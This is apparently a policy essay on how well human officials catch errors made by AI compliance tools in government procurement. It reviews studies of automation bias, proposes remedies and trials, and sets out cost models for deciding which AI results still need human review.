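Suppose a reviewer finds checking worth the effort only when the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer checks every file and corrects every error. If the vendor improves the AI to 96%, the reviewer stops checking, and 4% of decisions are wrong. The more accurate AI therefore leads to worse decisions, and this loss disappears only as its accuracy approaches 100%.

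Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job that needed strong mathematics. He knew the applicants' real maths scores, but the recruiters didn't. He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the good AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one, who spent longer on each résumé and were less likely to select the AI's choice automatically. The experiment predates today's language models, but the incentive it tested doesn't depend on how the AI works. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that similarly found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

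People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even with no machine to defer to. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. An AI checker can make breaches rarer in the same way. If one file in ten used to contain a breach and the AI now removes nine-tenths of those files, officials reviewing the files it passes will find a breach in roughly one in a hundred. The percentages won't carry over from luggage images to bid files, but removing most breaches would still make the ones the AI missed harder to spot.

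Well-written text adds to the effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. Yazan (2026) found that a warm conversational style made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Compliance memos are rarely warm, but a model can easily write them in the agency's house style, which may also make its mistakes more convincing.

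Disagreeing with the AI also takes more work than agreeing. In most offices, an official can accept a result with one click, but to overturn it they have to write a note and perhaps contact the bidder and explain the delay to a manager.

### Slips and rule errors in a trial of 2,784 people

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a trial that Bengio and colleagues cite in their discussion of automation bias, tested the effect of that extra work. It recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online work platform. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a statement, supposedly from an AI, which the person marked correct or incorrect (for example, that a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 tonnes). This is close to a routine compliance check, since the source document, the rule and the proposed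 answer were all on one screen. The researchers had written the statements themselves, and they scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had wrong statements.

Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a statement. They let more wrong statements through but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. Extra work therefore makes people more likely to agree, which is a problem for an office mainly worried about false clears, even if it doesn't necessarily make reviewers less accurate overall.

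The type of mistake mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of copying errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. For one other table, the AI's statement was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

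By analogy, a contract specialist would probably notice that an insurance amount doesn't match the certificate, but might miss that an exception to the rule applies. Contracting officers know procurement rules much better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so 31% is probably too low for them. The figures of around 80% for simple slips are probably too high, because more than half of the scored statements were wrong. No agency would buy a tool that inaccurate, and reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of slips if errors were rare.

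Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three statements were all correct or all wrong. This made no difference to how people handled the next seven. Three correct statements are a very short run, so the result doesn't contradict the research on tools that are right for months. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than enthusiasts, but fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways too.

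### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 125 caseworkers, whose work is closer to a contract specialist's. They work for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and help poor households apply for food assistance. They answered 45 multiple-choice questions on eligibility rules, such as whether a pensioner can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%. Because the researchers controlled the accuracy, better models have not made the results out of date.

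For 35 questions, the researchers could compare caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion with others who saw a right one or none. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All 35 | 38% | 19% | 73% |

Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% without help to 30%. The 30% is a rough figure because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but the drop is large. Routine procurement checks are also easy. An official who can look up a registration correctly may still sign a wrong result from the AI, and in that case the agency would have done better without the tool.

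The caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. They scored 73% on average with chatbots that were right 80% to 93% of the time, and only 76% with chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time. In both cases they would have done better to copy every suggestion. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70% of suggestions whatever its quality. If contracting officers behaved the same way, they would wrongly flag correct results and miss many of the AI's mistakes.

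One reason to expect better from contracting officers is that they can open the regulation or search the supplier database, whereas the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. The questions were also meant to be difficult, and only 4% of the caseworkers called themselves very familiar with the material. More than a third failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, but divided attention is normal in contracting offices too. Gosciak and colleagues kept these caseworkers in the main results because it is normal in their jobs.

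### Studies that found little or no automation bias

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the rounds where they could verify the answer by eye, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% with a statistical model.

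Both groups therefore resisted wrong advice most of the time, but they also failed to take up correct recommendations in about 45% of trials. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been tested extensively as when told testing was still under way, but this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results but can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, though the gap remained after the researchers allowed for that.

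Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in a first study with 605 people, a second with 904, and a third with 1,345 civil servants.

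This is good evidence that people don't defer to machines more than to other people. It doesn't show that they catch most mistakes, because the comparison was with a human adviser rather than with the correct answers. If officials accept 60% of wrong advice from both colleagues and software, a study of this kind would find no automation bias, even though most of the mistakes get through. For procurement, the finding mainly suggests that replacing a contract specialist's checks with an AI's need not make the contracting officer more deferential.

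The second Dutch study found that people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants in the third study did not show this bias. They took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

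*'Just like I thought'* reports a related result among Dutch police officers using a mock system that recommended where to patrol. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations from the system made no difference to their trust. Relying on their own judgement would help a contracting officer who already suspects the $1.2 million cleaning bid. It is less useful for catching an ordinary false clear, because most files are sound, so an officer usually expects a pass and a wrong pass matches that expectation.

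The broadest contrary evidence is *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The participants in those four were all experts working on tasks from their own jobs. About half of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and so gain by finishing quickly. These workers were making decisions they would never make in real life, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used medical experts on unfamiliar work. The rest used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias.

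Thirteen studies are few, and the ones with experts also differed from the rest in other ways. Many of the studies that found bias asked people for predictions, which they find harder to check than facts about the present. Dell'Acqua's recruiters are a clear exception to the pattern, since they were professionals doing tasks close to their normal work, and the experienced ones accounted for most of the effect.

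### Why the studies disagree

Whether participants answered before seeing the machine's answer explains much of the disagreement. The cadets had already committed to an answer and needed a reason to change it, whereas the caseworkers saw the suggestion beside the question and needed a reason to look further. Most compliance tools put officials in the caseworkers' position by showing the AI's verdict at the top of the file.

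Motivation also affects whether reviewers catch mistakes. Contracting officers know the rules and answer for the contracts they sign, so they have good reason to think about judgement checks, such as whether a company can clean a building for $1.2 million. On these checks they resemble the experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey. But confirming the fortieth registration of the week requires little expertise, almost never turns up a problem and takes time from more interesting work. For routine checks, the online workers and caseworkers may be a better guide to officers' behaviour than the experts are.

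The evidence therefore only partly supports Green's doubts about human oversight. It is fairly convincing for quick sign-off on routine checks where the reviewer sees the AI's result before forming a view. It is weaker for checks that require judgement, made by an experienced official with time to read the file, which is the kind of review Tillipman wants to protect.

### Remedies

The best-supported change is to have officials decide before they see the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche found that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it first. When people formed their own view and then compared it with the AI's, they used the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Deciding first also gives an official some chance of catching problems the AI missed, because someone who has read the fifth bid without guidance may notice the consultant. But the official does the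 whole check, so the AI saves no time on that file. An agency could do this for a one-minute database search, or for a minority of long files, but hardly for every staffing plan. People who decide first can also stick to their own view and ignore good advice, as the cadets did.

A variation is to have the AI give arguments for both possible answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. An office worried mostly about passing unqualified bidders might still use this method. Its tool could print, below each pass, the strongest reason to think that the bidder doesn't qualify.

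If agencies require written reasons only from officials who overturn a result, the trial by Beck and colleagues suggests that officials will overturn fewer results. A fairer form would take as much effort to accept a result as to overturn it. To confirm the third bidder's insurance, for instance, the specialist would type in the amount and page number from the certificate instead of ticking a box. This would probably catch the $500,000 certificate. It would not catch a forged one, and a specialist in a hurry could let another AI tool fill in the form.

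Links to the source passage are cheap and popular with developers. They should help reviewers catch copying errors, but they help less than hoped with errors of interpretation. Participants in Beck and colleagues' trial had the table and the definitions in front of them and still missed 69% of the errors that depended on a definition. Gosciak and colleagues recommend word-for-word citations from policy documents but had not yet tested whether these make caseworkers more accurate. They cite earlier work in which citations raised people's trust, which helps only if the answer is right. Ziadeh and Knoche add that tired readers may look only at what the AI has highlighted, so a link can draw attention away from the relevant page.

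Asking people to do their own research has had mixed results. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong. Yazan found that consulting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web searching did not. Participants chose what to consult, so this doesn't prove that a second tool would help everyone. An agency could test the idea cheaply by running a model from another developer on the same file and showing officials only the disagreements. This would miss errors where both models misread a clause in the same way.

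Planted errors can make up for the rarity of real ones. Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into some X-ray images and then shows the screener whether they found them. In laboratory work published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but that a short period of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert through a later period when targets were rare and they got no feedback. A contracting office could similarly slip test bids with known breaches into each official's queue and report the result the same day. The breaches would have to vary, or staff would learn to spot the test bids, and some would have to be omissions, as in the case of the re-formed cleaning company. Unlike the other remedies, planted errors also measure the catch rate.

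Some evidence also supports holding people personally accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors than people who were not accountable for either. Beck and colleagues instead offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, which made no clear difference. But the bonus was small, and the hardest errors may have been too difficult for people to catch. Contracting officers are already accountable for the contracts they sign. However, most also answer to managers for how quickly they award contracts, and a missed breach may never be discovered, so the pressure for speed is likely to be stronger from day to day.

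### Evidence from procurement and a trial that could settle the question

Almost none of this evidence comes from procurement. The participants were online workers, caseworkers, cadets, recruiters, police officers and civil servants judging teachers. The published accounts of the Veterans Affairs contract review and GSA's monthly sampling don't give the share of mistakes that reviewers caught.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest procurement study, though it concerns a different kind of review. It draws on interviews with 19 vendors and public officials and an analysis of 39 "FactSheets", standard forms on which vendors describe their AI products to US state and local governments. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checks whether vendors have completed it, and does much less to test whether the answers are accurate or technically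 sound. This fits the experiments, in which people check what they can easily see, but the study didn't measure how many errors reviewers missed.

A field trial could directly measure what share of the AI's mistakes reviewers catch. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a partial model from digital benefits services, an evaluation of a caseworker chatbot that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The pilot showed things that a single test session could not, including that staff tended to use the chatbot less without continued support from their organisations.

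To test this in procurement, an agency would randomly assign files to three groups. In the first, officials would see the AI's result and sign it off, as many do now. In the second, they would complete the check themselves before seeing the result. In the third, nobody would review the file until an independent team checked it before award. That team would also plant mistakes in all three groups, keep a list of them, and correct any that officials missed before those mistakes could affect who won a contract. It would record false clears separately from false flags, and wrong statements separately from omissions. It would also record how often officials overturned correct results and how much time they spent.

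The trial would have to be large. To distinguish a catch rate of 30% from one of 50% with the usual statistical confidence, each group of files that officials review must contain about 93 mistakes, and more if the same few officials handle many of them. If 2% of files contain a mistake, each group needs about 4,650 files. The agency could plant mistakes in 20% of files and need only a tenth as many files, but officials would soon become more alert, and the catch rate would look better than it is in normal work. Several agencies might therefore need to run the trial together over months. A trial of that length would also show whether reviewers grow less careful after seeing many correct results.

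If the group that only signs off caught a large share of the mistakes, including omissions, that would be strong evidence against removing the signature. If only the officials who checked first did well, their kind of review would work but take too long to use on every file, so the agency would have to choose which files get it. If neither group caught many omissions, adding more reviewers of the same sort would not help, and the agency would have to look for those mistakes outside the file, as auditors do.

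## Can people's time be moved from routine checks to judgement?

Much of the appeal of AI checking is that officials could stop confirming registrations and spend the time on harder questions, such as whether a company can really clean a building for $1.2 million. For that to happen, the agency must be able to separate routine checks from judgement checks, and officials must spend the hours saved on the harder work rather than on covering for staff who have left or processing a longer queue of bids.

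### Checks that look routine

Looking for a required document is routine, but deciding what to do when it's missing often takes judgement. If the software reports that a cleaning bidder's safety plan is missing, the company may have uploaded the plan under the wrong heading, described its safety procedures in the main proposal, or never written a plan. An official would probably forgive the first, might ask about the second and could reject the bid over the third.

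Checking for a lapsed registration can also require judgement, even though the database holds the exact dates. Law360's *Judge Denies Protest Of Updated SAM Registration Rule* describes a dispute over an Army solicitation with an outdated requirement for bidders to be continuously registered. The Army removed the requirement, which kept the winning contractor eligible, and a Court of Federal Claims judge ruled that it had acted to promote competition. A tool that checked bids against the original solicitation could have applied the requirement correctly and still disqualified the winner. Someone had to notice that the requirement was out of date and decide to drop it.

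Names that nearly match cause a different problem. Suppose the exclusion list contains Northgate Cleaning Services LLC, and the bidder is North Gate Cleaning Inc., at another address in the same city. A strict matching rule misses any connection between them, while a loose rule flags every honest company with a similar name. Wherever the agency sets the rule, a person has to compare owners and addresses in the doubtful cases. Poor records create more of these cases. *GSA OIG Flags FAS Product Data Gaps in Pricing System* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GSA's inspector general found discrepancies in manufacturers and part numbers in the agency's pricing data. Those are product records, but supplier names can contain similar errors.

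A bid can also meet a requirement using different wording. For example, an agency may require "a supervisor on site during all working hours", and a bidder may offer "a lead cleaner on each shift with authority to stop work". A current language model will often identify these as a possible match. The agency must decide whether a supervisor who also cleans is good enough, and apply the same answer to the other bidders.

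In each example, the agency can still automate the first step and send the doubtful cases to a person. The share of time saved is smaller than the share of checks automated, because the doubtful cases take longer. Suppose a specialist does 100 checks, of which 90 take three minutes each and ten take half an hour each. If the AI takes over the 90 quick ones, it does 90% of the checks but saves only 4.5 of the specialist's 9.5 hours, or 47%. Any time people spend reviewing the AI's results reduces that saving.

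### Product codes at the Interior Department

At the Department of the Interior, a clerical choice of product code determined whether an information technology (IT) official looked at a purchase. The purchasing software assigns approvers based on the unit price and the product code, and the catch-all codes for "other" services do not trigger IT approval.

DOI OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Did Not Always Appropriately Classify* (2025) examined 167 purchases, worth about $52 million, from the 8,764 that staff had filed under three of these codes. It found that 98 of them, worth nearly $40 million, were IT purchases that had missed the required approval, including an $11.4 million purchase of cloud hosting. The sample included ten purchases by the Office of the Chief Information Officer, which oversees the department's IT, and all ten had the wrong code.

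The 59% error rate doesn't apply to all 8,764 purchases, because the inspectors picked the sample by judgement and concentrated on likely errors. They sampled about a third of the purchases where both the description and the supplier pointed to IT, and fewer than 1% of those where neither did.

Staff said they made mistakes partly because they had trouble finding the right code among thousands and reused old ones. Many did not know that an "other" code would exempt a purchase from IT approval. People who entered requests also relied on corrections by acquisition staff, who did not always make them.

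Some of the choices required judgement, even though picking a code from a menu looks like a routine check. In one case, staff defended the "other" code for web subscriptions because managers and personnel officers used the subscriptions for advice on common workplace problems. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, which had read the same description, considered them IT because they gave online access to technology resources.

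Interior has already added three bots, and GovWin IQ mentions a proposed chatbot for the product codes. A good model would probably choose codes more accurately than staff who have little training and a menu of nearly 10,000 entries, but it would still make mistakes. If it labelled office furniture as IT, an IT official would waste a few minutes correcting the code, whereas if it labelled cloud hosting as "other", the purchase would go ahead without any IT official knowing about it. The code determines which purchases get IT review, as the sorting rules do in a tiered scheme, although choosing it may seem like data entry.

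A fairly undemanding safeguard would be to have an IT official look briefly at every purchase under the catch-all codes. The 8,764 purchases came in over about 33 months, or about 265 a month. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 44 hours a month for the whole department. This seems a good use of hours saved elsewhere, provided the department still has someone to do the work.

### Where the saved hours went

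The General Services Administration's *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), a guide to eliminating, optimising and automating work, estimates that more than 190 automated applications saved the agency over two million hours in purchasing and other work between 2019 and 2025. It estimates that GSA saved another 115,000 hours a year by dropping requirements and 125,000 by simplifying processes. According to a note, staff calculated these last two figures before the projects started, from the capacity the manual work took up, and the figures are unaudited. They therefore describe the size of the old task, and would not change if an employee now spent an hour a day correcting a bot.

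GSA aims to shift a million hours from low-value to high-value work over the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years. That is 500,000 hours a year, or about 240 full-time employees' work. In April 2026 Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said the agency had identified about 400,000 hours, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). By June it was more than halfway to its goal, according to Washington Technology's *GSA publishes ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies* (2026). Lynch said the aim was to put people on more valuable work, not to replace them. He also said that this would help with "some of the workforce challenges we've had". GSA had lost staff over the previous year, and any hours spent covering for them are not available for work such as examining prices more closely.

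GSA's finance office shows how these two uses of time can be confused. *GSA's CFO Office Targets 200,000 Hours of Workload Redeployed* (2018) describes a plan to move more than 200,000 hours a year to "higher-value mission work". The 2026 playbook reports that the office's staff fell from 450 to 343 under a hiring freeze from 2018 to 2020. At 2,080 paid hours a year each, those 107 jobs come to about 223,000 hours, slightly more than the office had planned to redeploy. The playbook also describes the freeze as an added incentive for employees to automate their work.

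The office's results nevertheless improved. It certified funds on time in 95.9% of cases, up from 87.7%, and the share of overdue invoices fell from 2.58% to below 1%. It also dropped second-level financial reviews that had not been finding discrepancies. An agency should have that kind of evidence before it removes a review layer, although reviewers may find nothing because they miss things. The office seems to have done its routine work faster with fewer people, which benefits taxpayers, but neither account records more time spent on judgement.

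Contracting offices have lost many people since then. GSA's acquisition workforce shrank by 30% in 2025, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says ‘community readiness’ poses challenge to acquisition overhaul* (2026). At Veterans Affairs, contracting staff fell by about 15% between April and November 2025, leaving 2,658 contracting officials, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Veterans Affairs* (2026). GAO also found that the department's contract spending had grown by 166% after inflation between 2016 and 2025, to more than $78 billion. The cuts were part of a wider reduction in which 18 of 22 large agencies lost more than a tenth of their staff in 2025 (GAO, 2026).

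Tillipman and Schooner wrote in 2025 that the cuts had left some agencies unable to perform basic procurement functions. They cite reports that all purchasing at the Office of Personnel Management stopped after layoffs. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) warns contractors that cuts at the Pentagon could slow awards and contracting officers' decisions. But Lynch maintained that having fewer people had not slowed GSA.

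An older survey gives a rough idea of whether automation could make up for cuts of this size. Rigas, Murphy and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than 243,000 federal employees considered an average of 13.2% of their working time low-value, or just over five hours a week. If a contracting office fit that average and automated all of its low-value work, the remaining work would take 86.8% of the original hours. If the office had also lost 15% of its staff, it would have only 85% of those hours, leaving it slightly short. The survey covered all kinds of federal work, and contracting staff may do more routine checking than average. Employees may also consider a check low-value even if it occasionally catches something important. Still, a large cut in staff may use up all the time saved.

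The automation may still have helped. If Veterans Affairs had lost the same people without any new tools, the remaining officials might have had even less time for difficult contracts. In that case, the tools would have prevented a further loss of time for harder work, which shouldn't be described as moving time to it.

GSA has since started to rebuild. Robles (2026), in *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*, reports a recruitment drive at the agency's procurement arm. In time this could free experienced officials for judgement work, but at first they will have to train the newcomers while still learning the rewritten FAR themselves. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, said at a think tank event in February 2026 that the agency was "not there" yet in retraining its existing staff, according to FedScoop.

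### Five hundred responses instead of ten

The amount to check may also grow as AI makes each check quicker. Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the Department of Transportation, said in October 2026 that the department used to get about ten responses to a request for information or proposals. He said it now gets 500 because "everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us". *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports his remarks and describes vendors that sell tools for drafting such responses.

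If the number of responses grows by a factor *v*, and AI cuts the time an official spends on each by a share *s*, the total time changes by a factor of

*v* × (1 − *s*)

Officials save time overall only if *s*, the share of time AI saves on each response, is greater than 1 − 1/*v*, where *v* is the factor by which the number of responses grows. If the number doubles, AI has to cut the time per response by more than half. If it rises from ten to 500, AI has to cut the time per response by more than 98%. For example, ten responses at two hours each used to take an official 20 hours. With a tool that cuts the time per response by 90%, 500 responses take 100 hours.

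Chaudhry gave these figures on a conference stage, and they are an impression from one department, not a count. He also combined requests for information with requests for proposals. Agencies use requests for information to learn about a market, and they can skim the answers or ignore most of them. Proposals compete for a contract, so the agency has to evaluate each one under the rules it announced. A fiftyfold rise in proposals would be far more serious than the same rise in answers to requests for information, and it isn't clear how much of the increase was in proposals.

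The new responses may also take more judgement per page. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, in a request to industry that Wilkinson quotes, said AI had made it easier to write polished and technically accurate proposals. It asked vendors how an agency could tell demonstrated ability from generated text. An agency could rely less on writing. The one buying the cleaning contract, for example, could ask the three leading bidders to walk through the building and explain how they would staff it. That would be a good use of an official's time, but the official has to read the written bids first. Tighter page limits or a short first round could reduce the reading, at some risk of excluding a good small company that writes badly.

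### Loss of skill

If an agency gives its officials only the difficult files, they might gradually get worse at judging them, because people learn what a suspicious bid looks like partly by handling hundreds of ordinary ones. For example, someone who has priced forty cleaning contracts knows roughly what night shifts cost. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in procurement, so the best evidence comes from medicine.

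In late 2021 four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. According to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

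The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study has weaknesses. Patients in the two periods differed in other ways, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the centres went from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 when examinations with AI are included. Tired or hurried doctors might also find less. He doubts someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

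A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
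|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI but did not clearly keep the benefit. A few of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

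The Norwegian doctors knew the AI was gone for good, whereas the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. That may explain part of the difference, if people become less watchful when they are used to help but recover once they know there is none. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. A quick and permanent loss of skill among experienced people looks unlikely, though a temporary loss of alertness is still plausible.

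The comparison with procurement is loose, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill, and a contracting officer who stops searching databases has little visual skill to lose. But the risk in procurement is greater in one respect. The doctors still performed every examination, with the AI marking parts of the screen, while a contracting officer whose AI clears the simple files may never open them and so get no practice.

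Neither study covers beginners, who are most at risk. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A contract specialist who joins GSA next year might do very few routine checks without AI, and would then have no earlier skill to rely on. Koses described the loss of entry-level staff as a problem for building a future workforce, and new recruits will solve it only if they learn the work. Checking forms and registrations may be dull, but it teaches trainees to tell minor slips from gaps that matter.

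### Keeping the skill

The simplest remedy is to keep giving people some files without the AI's result. For example, the software could pick one file in twenty at random for each specialist and hide its findings until the specialist has finished. The files should rotate through every type of purchase, so that specialists don't forget how to check a software licence after a year of cleaning contracts. The choice should also be random because an official who sees only doubtful files may come to think that most bidders are cheating.

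Trainees would need to do many more routine checks themselves, perhaps all of them for the first few months. They could compare their answers with the AI's at the end of each file and discuss the disagreements with a senior colleague. The office could reduce the share of checks they do themselves as their accuracy rises. This training takes up senior officials' time, and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to skip it.

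Having staff check one file in twenty without the AI would use up about 5% of the time it saves, if those files are no harder than the rest. The office could regularly measure how well its staff work without the AI and notice a decline within a year or so. Staff could also still do the checks by hand if the AI had to be switched off. This practice would not preserve every skill. Officials learn to judge low prices partly by seeing which cheap contractors later fail, so the office should also tell the person who judged each bid how the contract turned out.

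### Evidence that attention has moved

An agency can save thousands of hours on routine checks and still give each purchase less thought than before. Suppose an office has 20 staff who each work 1,700 hours a year. Together they handle 2,000 files a year, and each file takes 6.8 hours of routine checking. The table shows how much time remains for everything else as the AI halves the routine work, three people leave and the number of files grows by a tenth.

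| Situation | Total hours | Routine hours | Other hours per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 34,000 | 13,600 | 10.2 |
| AI halves routine work | 34,000 | 6,800 | 13.6 |
| Three staff also leave | 28,900 | 6,800 | 11.1 |
| Files also rise by 10% | 28,900 | 7,480 | 9.7 |

In this example, officials end up with half an hour less per file for prices, conflicts of interest and everything else, even though the AI works as promised and a report on hours saved would look excellent. To reveal this, the agency has to publish the number of staff and files alongside the hours saved. GSA's playbook gives "annualized capacity created or redeployed" as an example goal, which combines new capacity and its actual use in one number. The same list of examples also includes staff cuts.

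The agency would also need to know how people spend the remaining hours, since some will go to meetings. Staff could record what they are doing at a few random moments each week, because managers' estimates are not good enough. The records would start several months before the agency introduces the AI, and should separate routine checks, corrections to the AI's work, and judgement checks such as price analysis.

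The files contain further evidence. The agency could count how often officers asked a bidder to explain a low price, phoned a previous customer or sought legal advice about a conflict, and compare similar purchases before and after the change. It should keep these counts out of performance targets, or officers will make unnecessary calls to raise the numbers. A panel could also read a sample of award decisions without knowing their dates and grade how well each one explains the choice. AI can now write good explanations, so the panel would also need to question the officers.

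The purchasing rules and the workforce are also changing, so comparing one year with the next would show little about the tool's effect. The agency could introduce the tool in its offices in random order, a few each quarter, and compare those that have it with those still waiting. If officers with the tool spent more hours per file on prices and conflicts, and found more problems, their time would have moved to judgement. If they only handled more files per person, the agency would have gained speed or saved on salaries, but its officials would not be examining the $1.2 million bid more closely.

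## How many files people still need to check

The time officials have for the $1.2 million bid depends partly on how many routine results they still have to confirm. Factory inspection methods can help an agency work out that number. Agencies rarely publish the figures these methods require, so the contracting examples here use invented figures.

### When a review is worth its cost

The value of reviewing a file depends on the chance that the AI got it wrong (*p*), the catch rate (*s*) and the loss averted when the reviewer finds the mistake (*L*). If the review costs *c*, it pays for itself when

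*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the AI wrongly clears 0.5% of an office's small orders, reviewers catch 60% of these mistakes, and each catch saves $20,000. A review is then worth an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $60. If each review takes a specialist 40 minutes and costs $45, the office should keep reviewing these orders. If reviewers catch only 30% of the mistakes, a review is worth $30, and the office loses an average of $15 per review.

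If the office could raise the catch rate back to 60% at the same cost, it would gain $15 a file instead of taking that loss. A slower review that cost $70 a file and caught 90% of the mistakes would be worth $90, a gain of $20. A low catch rate is therefore as good a reason to improve the review as to drop it, and the manager should work out the cost of both. This requires knowing the catch rate, which the office can measure by planting errors in some files.

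The loss averted is usually much less than the value of the contract, because a supplier that the AI should have stopped may still do most of the work properly. It should include the harm to honest bidders, even though that harm never appears in the agency's budget. The loss also varies widely between purchases, so an agency should apply the rule to each type of purchase separately. If a mistake on the $2 million cleaning contract would cost $200,000, a review with the same error and catch rates is worth $600. On an order of paper towels where a mistake would cost $500, it is worth $1.50.

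Reviewers also overturn correct results, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles did. If a reviewer wrongly overturns a correct result with probability *w*, and each such reversal costs *D*, the review pays only when

*p* × *s* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *D* > *c*

Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of the correct results on the small orders, and each wrong reversal costs $2,000 in delay and extra work. The value of a review then falls from $60 to about $40, which is less than the $45 it costs. Because nearly all the results are correct, even a low rate of wrong reversals can cancel the benefit of review.

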